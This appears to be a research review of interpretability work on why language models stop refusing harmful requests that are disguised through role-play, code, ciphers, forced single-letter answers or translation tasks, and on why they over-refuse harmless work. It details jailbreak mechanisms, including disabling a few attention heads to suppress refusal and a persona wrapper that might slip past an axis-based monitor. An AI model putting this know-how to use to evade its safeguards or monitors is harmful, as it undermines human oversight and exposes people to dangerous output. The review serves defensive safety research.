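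A model's position on the axis partly predicts harmful answers before the request arrives. Lu and colleagues set a role in the first turn of a conversation, measured the position of the model's response, and asked a harmful question in the second turn. The correlation between position and the rate of harmful answers had a magnitude of 0.39 to 0.52, so position accounts for roughly 15 to 27 percent of the variation. The angel and demon roles lay about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers, so distance alone doesn't indicate malice.

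The researchers also tested an edit called activation capping, which acts only when the model has moved too far from the Assistant end:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\, 0)$$

Here $v$ is the Assistant Axis and $\tau$ is the lowest value allowed along it. If $v=(1,0)$ and $\tau=2$, an activation of $(0.5,3)$ becomes $(2,3)$, while $(3,3)$ stays the same. Capping activations in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80 reduced harmful responses by nearly 60 percent without lowering scores on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Those tests don't include harmless role-play, where users often want the model to move away from the Assistant, so it is unknown whether capping makes role-play worse.

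There are reasons to doubt that drift along this axis causes the weak contrast at the start of the answer. When Chowdhury and colleagues used steering to undo the change that came with adding a persona to the scenario and instructions, harmful answers fell by 16 points in Gemma and about 4 in Llama, and hardly changed in the two Qwen models. Their personas were also professionals, and Lu and colleagues found that roles such as researcher and lawyer already lie near the Assistant end. Neither paper tests this, but a wrapper with a professional persona might stop a model from refusing while barely moving it along the axis, and a monitor that tracked only the axis would then miss it.

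## Harmful requests in code, cipher or fixed answer formats

In lists and role-play, the harmful request keeps its ordinary wording, and the models apparently still represented its harm when processing it. Code and ciphers change the wording, so they are a harder test of whether a model detects harm. A fixed answer format leaves the request readable but restricts the reply, for example to a single letter.

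Harmful content can appear in coding requests in two ways. The user may want something harmful and express the request as a programming task, or the task may be ordinary but the program contains harmful words, such as a slur used as a variable name. Refusal is not always right in the second case, since a developer who maintains a word filter needs offensive words in the code.

### Harmful words in ordinary code

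Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Harmfulness Testing for Code Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4o-mini and four open code models of about 7 billion parameters. They gave the models short Java programs and asked for changes that would introduce one of 100 harmful words or phrases. Some prompts asked for refactoring (restructuring a program without changing what it does) and put the word in a name. Others asked for a comment containing the word. The table gives the average share of each response in percent.

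| Response | Refactoring | Comment |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful word, no warning | 65.9 | 66.9 |
| Harmful word, with a warning | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| No harmful word, with a warning | 7.5 | 20.5 |
| No harmful word, no warning | 26.0 | 11.2 |

The models declined with a warning almost three times as often in the comment task as in the refactoring task. Tan and colleagues suggest that refactoring is harder and distracts the models from the harmful content, but the models reproduced the harmful word about equally often in both tasks. The increase in warnings was roughly matched by a drop in responses with neither the word nor a warning. Many of those responses were failures to do the task. CodeLlama, for instance, sometimes explained the program instead of changing it. The averages also hide differences between models. Reproduction without a warning was more common for comments than for refactoring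 in DeepSeek-Coder (89 versus 64 percent) but less common in Qwen2.5-Coder (49 versus 72 percent).

These counts don't show whether the models detected that the words were harmful. A follow-up, *Think Before You Code* (Tan, Wang and Tan, 2026), gives some indirect evidence that at least one model could. The researchers took standard Python exercises and added an instruction to give a parameter an offensive name. On one set of 820 prompts, GPT-5.4-mini wrote code that passed the tests and left out the offensive name only 21 percent of the time, even though it reasons before answering. This rose to 90 percent when the prompt required a written check for harmful content before the code.

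The check's instructions made the task easier by mentioning offensive parameter names and including a worked example. Without the example, the figure was still 70 percent. GPT-5.4-mini could evidently recognise the words when told what to look for, so it usually failed because it either didn't assess them or didn't act on its assessment. The smaller code models improved less, with Qwen2.5-Coder going from 0.4 to 25 percent.

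### A harmful request written as code

For harmful requests expressed as programming tasks, there are direct measurements. *HARC* compared three kinds of wrapped or rewritten request in Llama-3.1-8B: persona framing, rewording in ordinary language, and code. It measured how strongly each expressed the harmfulness direction at the end of the user's instruction and the refusal direction in the template tokens after it. At layer 27 of 32, the results were as follows:

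| Prompts | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful | Strong | Strong |
| Plain harmless | Weak | Weak |
| Persona framing | Strong | Weak |
| Rewording | Negative | Present |
| Code | Near zero | Near zero |

The persona result agrees with Chowdhury and colleagues' role-play finding, but rewording gave nearly the reverse pattern. *HARC* attributes the negative readings to rewritten requests that resemble educational or safety-minded questions. Since rewording changes the request, at least on the surface, a lower harm reading may be partly correct.

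*HARC* concludes that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction, but the reworded requests expressed it and still got harmful answers. Either the signal was too weak to produce a refusal, or something later in the computation overrode it.

Harmful requests written as code are the main evidence that a model can fail to recognise harm, rather than recognising it and failing to act on it. In Llama, code prompts stayed near zero on the harmfulness direction at every layer, so the result doesn't depend on choosing layer 27. In Qwen2.5-7B, they overlapped with harmless prompts. The code result is the most consistent across the two models. For rewording in Qwen, *HARC* reports conflicting results, with moderate to high values on both directions in one passage and negative harm values in another.

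Two later results in the same paper fit this interpretation. A moderate harm signal appears once the model starts writing its answer, and training that strengthens existing harm signals is least effective on code.

Still, a reading near zero doesn't prove that the model failed to represent the harm. Zhao and colleagues found that activations grouped reliably by harmfulness only at the last token of the request. A program that contains a request usually continues after it, so the last token of the whole instruction probably belongs to the surrounding code. If the persona prompts ended with the request, their readings came from a position where harmfulness is easier to detect. The model may also represent harm in code along a direction that plain prompts don't reveal.

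Selection matters too. *HARC* plotted only prompts that had obtained harmful answers, and in its behavioural tests the 8-billion-parameter Llama gave harmful answers to only 35 percent of the requests in code. The prompts that failed may have produced stronger harm signals. (The 70-billion-parameter Llama gave harmful answers to 69 percent, so a larger model isn't necessarily safer here.)

Another weakness is that *HARC* compared harmful requests in code with plain harmless prompts, not with harmless requests in the same code wrapper. *Bleeding Pathways* (2025), which covers disguised requests in general, disguised harmless requests in the same way as harmful ones and trained linear probes on the last token of the prompt. The probes separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly when the requests were plain, but did much worse when they were disguised. This supports the view that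 disguise can weaken the harm signal and not just shift it. However, the last token is where refusal forms, so the harm could still have been readable earlier in the prompt.

The form of a request may also push a model towards writing code instead of refusing. In *SpecCloak*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that phrasing harmful requests as software requirements moved activations in five open models towards a direction associated with code output. They did not establish that this shift caused the drop in refusals.

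### Encoded text and the missing control

With ciphers and substitute alphabets, it is also unclear whether the model registers harm, and even the refusal counts are hard to interpret. Zhang and colleagues showed that Llama-3.1-8B refused harmful and harmless requests equally often when the requests were written in look-alike characters. To find out whether the characters or the surrounding template caused this, they put readable text in the same template. The table gives the percentage of harmful and harmless requests refused in a separate run with 100 of each.

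| Model | Plain text | Readable text in the template | Look-alike characters in the template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93 / 10 | 99 / 83 | 98 / 99 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 93 / 11 | 92 / 12 | 88 / 33 |
| Tülu-3-8B | 96 / 16 | 98 / 46 | 93 / 50 |
| Mistral-7B | 37 / 1 | 60 / 12 | 91 / 64 |

In Llama, the template caused most of the loss, reducing the harm gap between the two refusal rates from 83 to 16 points with no characters changed. In Qwen, the template had almost no effect, and changing the characters caused the loss. The template describes the text as encoded, which is false when the text is readable, so Llama may have been reacting to that mismatch as well as to the template's usual wording.

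Mistral refused 37 percent of plain harmful requests and 91 percent of encoded ones. It also started refusing most harmless requests, so the higher refusal rate does not show a large gain in safety.

Leaving out harmless requests can also hide the effect of safety training. Between the first and last public checkpoints from Tülu-3's chat training, the model's harm gap for look-alike characters rose from 20 to 46 points, while its refusal rate for harmful requests fell slightly, from 99 to 94 percent. A test with only harmful requests would have missed this improvement. The gap for plain text grew by about as much, from 55 to 80 points, so training improved how the model handled encoded requests but did not bring its performance on them closer to its performance on plain ones.

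Inability to read the text doesn't explain these results. All four models could restore most of the look-alike text, about equally well for harmful and harmless requests. They refused nearly everything in two encodings that none of them could read.

The judge also counted responses as refusals if they only repeated the encoded text or were irrelevant. Two other language models checked a sample and put an estimated 49 and 63 percent of the judged refusals in those categories. Excluding repetitions barely changed the harm gap for look-alike characters but changed it considerably for some other encodings. A model that repeats a cipher may not have activated anything like its usual refusal mechanism.

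### Why Zhang and colleagues withdrew their probe

Zhang and colleagues trained a linear probe for harmfulness on activations for the plain requests, then applied it to the encoded versions. The probe separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in all four models. This seemed to show that the models still represented the harm but no longer used it to decide whether to refuse.

The problem was that the probe was trained on 200 plain requests and tested on encoded versions of the same requests. An activation has thousands of coordinates, so a linear probe trained on only 200 examples can learn to recognise each one. If a model can decode a request, the encoded version produces an activation close to that of the plain version, and the probe can assign the right label without detecting harm. The probe could do well even if the researchers had labelled the requests at random.

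On requests left out of its training, the probe's scores fell to between 0.62 and 0.81, where 0.5 is chance, which was lower than its scores on new plain requests. The harmful requests were also longer than the harmless ones, averaging 86 characters compared with 74, and length alone gave an AUROC of 0.65. The lowest probe scores may therefore contain no information about harm.

Zhang and colleagues withdrew the result. They think the lower scores suggest a degraded representation of harm, but they don't claim to have shown this. A probe trained on plain text could also fail because encoding moves the same information to a different direction. Shuffling the labels, a common statistical check, did not catch the problem they found, which applies to any study that trains a probe on plain requests and tests it on wrapped versions of the same requests.

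### When the answer must be a single letter

A multiple-choice question keeps the hazardous content in ordinary language, so disguised wording can't explain any loss of refusal. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* studied this with WMDP, a public test of 3,668 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The paper compared two versions of each question, the usual one with an instruction to reply with only a letter and an open one without answer options. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B almost never refused in the letter format, even when they usually refused the open version.

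In Llama, the researchers measured the cosine similarity between the activations and the refusal direction at layer 11, on the marker that closes the user's turn:

| Prompts | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Harmful reference prompts | 0.34 |
| Hazardous questions, open version usually refused | 0.11–0.12 |
| The same questions in letter format | 0.035–0.038 |
| Harmless prompts | 0.03 |

The letter format removed about nine tenths of the difference in similarity between the refused questions and harmless prompts. The paper's description of roughly a threefold suppression understates this change because harmless prompts already score 0.03. In the open version, similarity was also higher for questions that Llama refused more often, but this relationship disappeared in the letter format.

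The measurement comes from a template token after the question, so it suggests that refusal didn't form but doesn't show whether the model detected the harm in the question. The letter format also added four options and used a different system prompt, so the required answer wasn't the only difference between the two versions.

A second experiment separated these factors using 154 questions that Llama usually refused in the open version but answered correctly in the letter format. When the prompt contained only the question and options, the probability that the response would begin with "I", the usual first word of Llama's refusals, was about 0.5. Adding the instruction to reply with a letter cut this to about 0.05, whether the instruction was in the system prompt or the user's message. Telling the model that it was answering a multiple-choice question had much less effect. Llama therefore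 refuses less in the letter format mainly because of the instruction rather than the presence of options.

Part of this drop is unavoidable. First-token probabilities add up to 1, and the correct letter now had a probability of about 0.75, leaving at most 0.25 for all other tokens. However, the reading at layer 11 suggests that the refusal signal was already weak before the letter became likely, so the letter may not have displaced a refusal that was still forming. The researchers estimated that the letter became likely between layers 15 and 18, using a tuned lens, a tool that translates activations at each layer into predictions of the next token.

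The researchers then disabled the ten attention heads that contributed most to the answer letters. The probability of the correct letter fell from 0.77 to about 0.65, and the probability of "I" rose from less than 0.01 to about 0.05. Disabling random heads from the same layers had almost no effect. The paper concludes that choosing a letter competes with refusal.

This can explain only part of the effect. The heads were in layers 24 to 31, and later layers can't influence earlier ones, so they can't have caused the weak refusal signal at layer 11. Disabling them also raised the probability of "I" to only 0.05, compared with 0.5 without the instruction. And when the letters become less likely, other tokens have to become more likely. Disabling random heads doesn't control for this, because it left the letters' probabilities almost unchanged. The instruction probably weakens refusal early,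 through an unidentified mechanism, and the letter then competes with the remaining refusal signal.

The evidence for Qwen3-8B is much weaker. Its similarities to the refusal direction were close to zero in both formats, the comparison included only 67 refused questions, and disabling the corresponding heads did not restore refusal.

Both models answered multiple-choice questions with about the same accuracy whether or not they refused the open-ended versions. A score on a multiple-choice safety test therefore measures what a model knows about a hazardous subject, but is a poor guide to whether the model would refuse to explain it.

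## Harmless tasks performed on harmful text

A user may paste in an openly harmful text and ask only for a translation, a summary or a label. Because the instruction is ordinary, we have to ask whether the model should refuse at all before we ask where refusal fails.

Im, Yuan and Färber (2026), in *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, studied requests to rewrite hate speech in neutral words. They separate two properties of a prompt $x$. The function $t(x)$ is 1 if the text is toxic, and $g(x)$ is 1 if the instruction itself is unacceptable, for example because it asks the model to endorse the hatred. A false refusal depends only on $g$:

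$$F = \{x \mid g(x) = 0 \text{ and the model refuses } x\}$$

A request to tone down an insult has $t=1$ and $g=0$, so refusing it is an error.

In *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026) also distinguish the harm of the task from the harm of the content, but they conclude the opposite, that a model should stop when it encounters harmful material during a harmless task, as a conscientious person would. They cite an international translators' association whose code of ethics, they say, requires members to refuse texts that could harm the public.

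### One translation, two users

Suppose a content moderator and a would-be attacker both ask a model to translate the same page of weapon instructions. The moderator needs the translation to decide whether to take the page down, and the attacker needs it to build the weapon. If their prompts are identical, the model's activations are too, so no probe could distinguish the two users. The model can only follow one policy for everyone who sends that prompt. The best policy depends on who those people mostly are, how much a translation would help the dangerous ones, and how much a refusal would hurt the others.

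OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out the company's intended behaviour for its models, directs them to carry out limited requests to translate, summarise or classify text that the user has supplied, even if they would otherwise have to withhold the output. OpenAI argues that the user already has the text, that many other tools can transform it, and that content moderators and others have legitimate uses for the result. The model must not add harmful material, fill in missing parts or correct dangerous instructions, and it must never produce sexual content involving minors. Under a separate rule, it should refuse users who reveal an illicit purpose, but an attacker who doesn't reveal one may still get the translation.

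The argument that the user already has the text is weaker when they need a translation to read it. It works well for threats and insults, since translating them doesn't teach anyone how to do anything, but less well for technical instructions that ordinary translation software handles badly. Whether to refuse therefore depends on the content as well as the task, but harmful content doesn't always justify refusal.

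### How often models do the work

Chu and colleagues had an uncensored model write answers to harmful questions and kept the 1,357 passages that OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged. They combined each passage with nine tasks and gave the prompts to nine models, including Llama-3-8B, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The same classifier judged the responses, and the table gives the average share it classified as harmful across the models.

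| Main source of the answer | Harmful responses by task, in percent |
|---|---|
| The user's text | Translation 51.2, summarisation 40.0, polishing 31.9 |
| The user's text and the model's knowledge | Explanation 35.2, story writing 32.5, extension 26.8 |
| The model's knowledge | Dissemination 14.5, style writing 9.5, topic writing 7.1 |

Translation yielded harmful output for about half the passages, but the models differed widely. The rate was 96 percent for Qwen3 and 61 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Llama-3-8B gave harmful responses in 4 percent of cases, averaged over all nine tasks.

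For translation, these figures mostly measure how often a model did what the user asked. The classifier had flagged every passage beforehand, so it would usually flag a faithful translation too. Many of these translations would be the correct response under OpenAI's rule, though passages about self-harm, more than two fifths of the total, come under separate rules. The models also repeated the user's harmful material more readily than they produced their own, so the order of the tasks is roughly what the rule calls for.

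Extending the passage is a clearer failure, because the rule forbids the model from adding to it. GPT-5.2 gave harmful responses to 35 percent of extension prompts, although those responses still drew heavily on the user's text.

Chu and colleagues say that over-refusal does not occur in their study, because their passages are so severe that no model should process them. They assume this rather than show it, since they never tested a wholly harmless passage and none of their tasks gave a legitimate reason for working on a harmful one.

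Mixing harmful and harmless text had an effect similar to the one in lists. In translation prompts built from hate passages, lowering the harmful share of the text from 100 to 10 percent raised the rate of harmful responses by 29 to 49 percentage points in four of six models. But refusing to translate a document that is nine-tenths harmless also leaves more harmless text untranslated.

### Does a safety check improve judgement?

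Chu and colleagues also told six older models to check each of the 94 passages in the hate category for safety before translating it. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful responses fell from 100 to 28 percent, and the rates for the other five ended below 5 percent. Each model's response matched its own safety verdict more than 93 percent of the time. The researchers infer that the models can tell harmful from harmless content but don't always use this ability.

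The close match suggests that the verdict affects the response. But since all 94 passages were harmful, a model that labelled everything harmful would have done just as well. Signal detection theory, a standard way to analyse yes-or-no decisions, separates good judgement from a general readiness to refuse:

$$d' = z(H) - z(FA), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(FA)]$$

Here $H$ is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, $FA$ is the share of harmless requests that it refuses, and $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. A higher $d'$ means the model's refusals better separate harmful requests from harmless ones, and a lower $c$ means the model refuses more readily.

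Suppose a model refuses 50 percent of harmful passages and 2 percent of harmless ones, and a safety check raises these figures to 98 and 50 percent. $d'$ stays at 2.05, while $c$ falls from 1.03 to −1.03. The model refuses more passages of both kinds but is no better at telling them apart.

Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, found something similar in 13 models. They kept the requests the same and varied the system prompt. Every model refused more readily with prompts that stressed refusing than with prompts that stressed answering, while the effects on $d'$ were smaller and less consistent. Clearer instructions also led to more refusals without reliably improving judgement. None of their prompts asked for a written verdict before the task, which might improve judgement more, so it is unclear how much of Chu and colleagues'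 improvement came from better judgement.

### Refusing harmless work

Models also refuse tasks that would reduce harm. Im and colleagues asked nine models to detoxify texts from three English collections of hateful or offensive posts, and refusal rates ranged from 3 to 32 percent, depending on the model and collection. These figures include responses that rewrote the text but added moral advice, so outright refusals were less common.

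Refusal rates were highest for the collection with the most references to social groups, even though its refused texts scored lower on toxicity than those from the other two. Texts about nationality were 1.6 times as common among the refusals as in the data, whereas texts about gender and sex were 0.8 times as common. Refusals therefore seem to depend partly on which social group a text is about.

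*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* examines such errors inside Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers put harmless, sensitive-sounding and openly harmful texts into tasks such as translation and sentiment analysis. They define over-refusal as refusing a benign task whatever the text contains, so they count a refusal to translate a question about making chlorine gas as an error. Chu and colleagues would count a refusal to translate a harmful passage as a success, but a 300-token passage may contain instructions, which a question doesn't. The researchers don't apply their definition consistently, since they list 32 refusals of sentiment analysis and 34 of translation as correct, presumably because the text was openly harmful.

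In a larger set of 12 tasks, Llama's over-refusal rate was 37 percent for translation, 28 percent for sentiment analysis and 24 percent for picking out keywords. It was below 2 percent for labelling parts of speech and for shuffling words. The harmfulness of the output can't explain this pattern, since a sentiment label is a single word that contains none of the text, while labelling parts of speech reproduces all of it. The tasks did not all use the same texts, which may account for some of the difference.

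### Over-refusals stay with their task

The researchers trained linear probes on the activations at the final token. One probe identified the task with 80 percent accuracy at the first layer and 99 percent by layer 6. The researchers expected this because each task has its own fixed instruction, which can be recognized by its words. Another probe separated over-refusals from correct refusals almost perfectly from the earliest layers. The researchers warn that this probe may have learned differences in wording, since harmful instructions use different words from sensitive but harmless requests and the texts came from different datasets.

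The silhouette score measures how tightly activations cluster by comparing each point's distance to its own group with its distance to the nearest other group. A score of 1 means compact, well-separated groups, and a score near 0 means that they overlap. With prompts grouped by task, the score peaked at 0.45 in layer 12 of 32. With prompts within a task grouped by whether the model refused or answered them, it peaked later and reached only 0.17. The activations for a wrongly refused translation therefore lie a short distance from those for answered translations, not among those for refused harmful requests.

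That short displacement also differs between tasks. Refusals of harmful requests mostly share one direction, computed as a difference in means between refused harmful and answered harmless prompts. The average over-refusal direction only partly overlaps with it (cosine similarity 0.41 at layer 17).

A small example shows why removing the shared direction affects correct refusals more. Suppose that, relative to answered prompts, refused harmful requests lie at $(5,0,0)$, over-refused translations at $(1,2,0)$ and over-refused sentiment analyses at $(1,0,2)$. Removing the first coordinate leaves

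$$(0,0,0), \qquad (0,2,0), \qquad (0,0,2)$$

The harmful requests now look like answered prompts, but the over-refusals keep most of their displacement, each in its own direction.

In Llama, removing the shared direction lowered refusals of both kinds. The researchers compared this with a task-specific method from *SafeConstellations* (Maskey et al., 2026). That method relies on prompts for each task following a consistent path through the layers, with a predictable shift between refused and answered prompts. It steers activations towards the answered path only for tasks prone to over-refusal. The table gives refusal rates in percent.

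| Type of refusal | Before | Shared direction removed | Task-specific steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct refusal of harmful requests | 65 | 20 | 30 |
| Over-refusal | 55 | 25 | 0 |

Removing the shared direction eliminated about 69 percent of the correct refusals and 55 percent of the over-refusals. Correct refusals fell more, as predicted, but the difference is not large and comes from a single run. The original five-task dataset had only 48 over-refusals, all from translation and sentiment analysis. Task-specific steering was much better at eliminating over-refusals, but it still eliminated more than half of the correct refusals.

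The geometric difference is also much weaker in other models. The researchers computed a direction for each task and measured how much of the whole set its single best direction could capture:

| Model | Correct refusals | Over-refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.7% | 46.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.9% | 74.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 73.5% | 67.3% |

One direction therefore summarises over-refusals nearly as well as correct refusals in Qwen and Gemma. Results from Joad and colleagues also suggest that the overlap depends on the model. Removing their direction for harmless requests that sound dangerous reversed 74 percent of the refusals of harmful prompts in an older Qwen model, 33 percent in Llama-3 8B and 4 percent in Gemma 2 9B. They tested plain requests rather than tasks performed on a text, so the comparison is approximate.

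### Does the model settle the task first?

For over-refusals, it is fairly clear that activations separate by task before they separate refused prompts from answered ones within the same task. The same order appears in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 4B. The model has apparently identified the kind of task by the time an over-refusal can be read from its activations.

The order is less clear for harmful requests. In Llama, the gap along the shared direction between harmful prompts the model refuses and harmless prompts it answers peaks at layers 11 and 17. The first peak comes just before the task-cluster peak at layer 12. Differences in wording may account for part of the gap, but the data don't show that the model always identifies the task before it begins to refuse.

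Even for over-refusals, the order doesn't prove that how the model represents the task causes the refusal. One test is to take a text that the model refuses to translate but agrees to label for parts of speech, and patch activations from the labelling prompt into the translation prompt. If the model then stopped refusing, those activations would be enough to prevent the refusal, although they might encode more than which task was requested.

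The researchers took one attention head at a time and replaced its final-token output in refused prompts with its output from answered prompts. The most effective heads, in layers 29 and 30, each reversed only 3 of 49 over-refusals, and no head reversed any of the ten correct refusals tested. No single head seems to control the decision at the final token in these prompts.

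## The attention heads that carry harm to the refusal

In role-play, the contrast between harmful and harmless requests stays strong at the request tokens but weakens at the position where the answer starts. Only attention heads can move information from the request to that position, so they are the likely cause, although an MLP there could also weaken the signal after it arrives.

There is evidence that an attention head can give a harmful request less weight when the request is inside a wrapper, and also that it can pass on content from the wrapper that cancels what the request contributes.

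### Tracing refusal back through the heads

In *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, Yin, Han and Li (2026) looked for the attention heads that feed the refusal direction in Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, which both have 32 layers, numbered from 0. They used Arditi and colleagues' method to compute the direction, at layer 14 in Llama-2 and layer 12 in Llama-3, and traced it backwards.

What a head passes on from a token is roughly a fixed matrix $W$ times that token's activation $x$. The part of the output $y = Wx$ that lies along the refusal direction $r$ is then

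$$\langle y, r\rangle = \langle x, W^{\top} r\rangle$$

so $W^{\top} r$ is the input direction that the head turns into a refusal signal. Suppose $W$ turns $(x_1, x_2)$ into $(2x_2, x_1)$ and $r = (1,0)$. Then $W^{\top} r = (0,2)$. The input $(3,1)$ becomes $(2,3)$, which has a component of 2 along $r$, and $(3,1)\cdot(0,2)$ is also 2.

Yin and colleagues applied this rule to every head in a layer, added up the results to get a direction for the layer below, and repeated the process down to layer 0. Each head then gets a score for how much its output at the answer-start position contributes to refusal.

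The scores are rougher for early heads. The researchers acknowledge that they left out MLPs and normalisation. Their published rule also follows only routes that pass through a head in every layer, although the residual stream lets an early head's output reach layer 12 directly.

### Suppressed heads and persistent heads

The researchers compared each head's scores on harmless prompts, on plain harmful requests that the model refused, and on attack versions of the same requests that got harmful answers. The attacks included tuned suffixes, automatically rewritten prompts and long series of examples, so not all of them nest the request in other content.

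They measured how much two sets of scores overlap, from 0 for separate sets to 1 for identical ones. They kept the heads whose scores for harmful and harmless prompts overlapped by less than 0.5, and used the same threshold to decide whether the attacks had shifted a head's scores.

| Heads | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Examined | 480 | 416 |
| Respond to harm, little changed by attacks | 43 | 80 |
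| Respond to harm, lower score under attack | 20 | 21 |
| Respond to harm, higher score under attack | 19 | 17 |

More than 60 percent of the suppressed heads, which have lower scores, are in layers 0 to 3. The persistent heads, which have higher scores, are mostly in layers 5 to 12. The counts depend heavily on the threshold. Llama-3 has 7 suppressed heads at a threshold of 0.4 and 45 at 0.6.

To find out which words caused the shifts, Yin and colleagues split each score into contributions from the request and from the text the attack added. The request typically contributed almost nothing to either class of heads. The added text lowered the suppressed heads' scores by about 1.5 standard deviations and raised the persistent heads' scores by about as much.

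Yin and colleagues conclude that the persistent heads help sustain a representation of harm that attacks fail to erase. But if most of the heads' activity comes from the added text, they may be responding to strange or manipulative wording, whether or not the request is harmful. Putting harmless requests into the same attacks would test this, but the comparison did not include any.

Disabling the persistent heads during attacks reduced overall activity in the middle layers by 18 percent in Llama-2 and 14 percent in Llama-3, so most of it has other sources. This measure ignores sign, which means that it also counts activity that works against refusal. The researchers did not test whether the persistent heads affect the answer. (They also built a detector on activity that survives attacks, but it reads a much wider set of heads.)

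### Eight heads in a small model

The evidence that the suppressed heads matter is stronger. Weakening the contribution of eight of them raised the attack success rate on plain harmful requests from about zero to 95 percent in Llama-3-8B and 82 percent in Llama-2-7B. Doing the same to about 20 random heads raised it to only 4 and 10 percent, respectively. A stricter control would choose random heads from the same early layers as the suppressed heads, because a change there passes through more of the network.

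In Llama-3-70B, weakening eight heads had almost no effect, and it took about 40 to bring the rate to 97 percent. That is just under 0.8 percent of the model's 5,120 heads, about the same share as eight of the smaller model's 1,024, so the higher number doesn't necessarily mean the mechanism is more robust. The 70B result comes from only 50 requests, and the researchers identified the heads from just 40 successful attacks.

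Yin and colleagues present suppressing these heads as one sufficient way to stop a model refusing, and do not claim that it is the only way attacks work. An attack may weaken the heads by a different amount and also change much else in the model. Restoring the heads during an attack and checking whether refusals return would test whether the suppression causes the harmful answers. Chowdhury and colleagues did something similar when they replaced heads' outputs under role-play, but their most effective heads were in layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B, and Yin and colleagues searched Llama-3-8B only up to layer 12.

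The head classes also come from a heavily filtered sample. From about 10,000 attempts per model, the researchers kept only the pairs in which the model refused the plain request and answered the attack version, which left 378 pairs for Llama-2 and 176 for Llama-3. The filter has to exclude requests the model never refused, but it also removes failed attacks, which presumably make up most of the other attempts. If the same heads are also suppressed when an attack fails, their suppression doesn't decide the outcome. The filter may also favour the kinds of attack that work on each model.

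This problem affects the eight-head result less because that test used plain requests. The filter matters more for the claim that attacks succeed by suppressing early heads and leaving middle ones active. That claim describes the few attacks that worked on these models and may not hold for nested requests in general.

### Does the model attend less to the request?

Hu, Chen and Ho (2025), in *Attention Slipping*, look instead at how much attention the request receives. They added up the attention to the harmful request from the last token before the answer, and divided the total by the same sum for the plain prompt. A ratio of 0.3 means that the request gets 30 percent of the attention it would get alone. They tested Gemma 2 9B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B.

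Some loss is unavoidable, because any added text takes a share of the attention. Hu and colleagues controlled for this by keeping the suffix at 60 tokens while an automated search tuned it. In Gemma, the median ratio across all layers and heads fell from about 0.8 to 0.3 during the search, a drop that length can't explain. The ratio also fell in the other three models.

For attacks that use other kinds of text, the researchers replaced part of the wrapper with the letter "x" and then restored it in steps. As they restored more of the original text, the attack succeeded more often and the request received less attention. This is weaker evidence, since ordinary text unrelated to any attack may also draw more attention than a row of identical letters.

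Hu and colleagues also tried to reverse the effect by sharpening attention, which moves weight towards the tokens that already have the most. On attack prompts that had all succeeded before, the success rate fell to between 28 and 75 percent, depending on the model. But sharpening doesn't necessarily return attention to the request. If a head gives the wrapper 80 percent of its weight and the request 20 percent, squaring and rescaling the weights gives 94 and 6 percent. They acknowledge that the method may sometimes work by making the model overlook the request and write something irrelevant. The result therefore doesn't show that restoring attention to the request restores refusal.

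In *Safety in Batches?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) report greater attention to harmful questions in the list experiments. This doesn't directly contradict the result from Hu and colleagues, because they measured attention just before the response, not during it.

### Less attention or opposing content?

The two explanations describe different parts of the same sum. If a head gives the request a share $p$ of its weight and the other text gets the rest, its contribution to refusal is

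$$z = p\,s_{\text{request}} + (1-p)\,s_{\text{other}}$$

where $s$ measures how strongly the content from each part promotes refusal, with typical harmless text at zero. Suppose the request has a value of 4:

| Case | $p$ | $s_{\text{other}}$ | $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 0.5 | 0 | 2 |
| Less attention, neutral wrapper | 0.1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Same attention, opposing wrapper | 0.5 | −2 | 1 |
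| Less attention, opposing wrapper | 0.1 | −2 | −1.4 |

A wrapper can therefore suppress the refusal signal and also draw attention away from the harmful request. These effects can reinforce each other, since a wrapper that opposes refusal weakens the signal more when it gets more attention. Arditi and colleagues found both a weaker refusal signal and redirected attention when they tested a suffix on Qwen 1.8B.

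But lost attention alone can lower a head's score only to the level of a harmless prompt. In the suppressed heads, the added text contributed about −1.5 standard deviations relative to harmless prompts, so its content must also have worked against refusal. Lost attention could still explain why the request itself contributed so little. Yin and colleagues report only the product of attention weight and content, so their results don't show how much each changed.

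Hu and colleagues' average covers every head, and most heads probably have little to do with refusal, so it could fall sharply even if the few heads that matter still attended to the request as before. A decisive experiment would measure attention weight and content separately in the suppressed heads, then restore one at a time.

### How concentrated is refusal?

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, scored heads by how much of their output lies along the refusal direction. They tested Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and two Qwen models of about 7 billion parameters on 50 harmful requests. In Llama-2, a few heads ranked near the top for every request, including two in layer 12 and two in layer 16.

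Disabling the top heads made all four models give more harmful answers, though the example of a harmful answer from Llama-3 came after disabling 50 heads, about 5 percent of the total. The ranking used the size of each head's score and ignored its sign, so some of the top heads may work against refusal.

Attacks lowered the combined score of the top eight heads in Llama-2, but different attacks weakened different heads. One kind of attack raised the score of a head in layer 16 while reducing the score of another in layer 12 almost to zero. The attacks therefore probably don't all exploit the same small set of heads.

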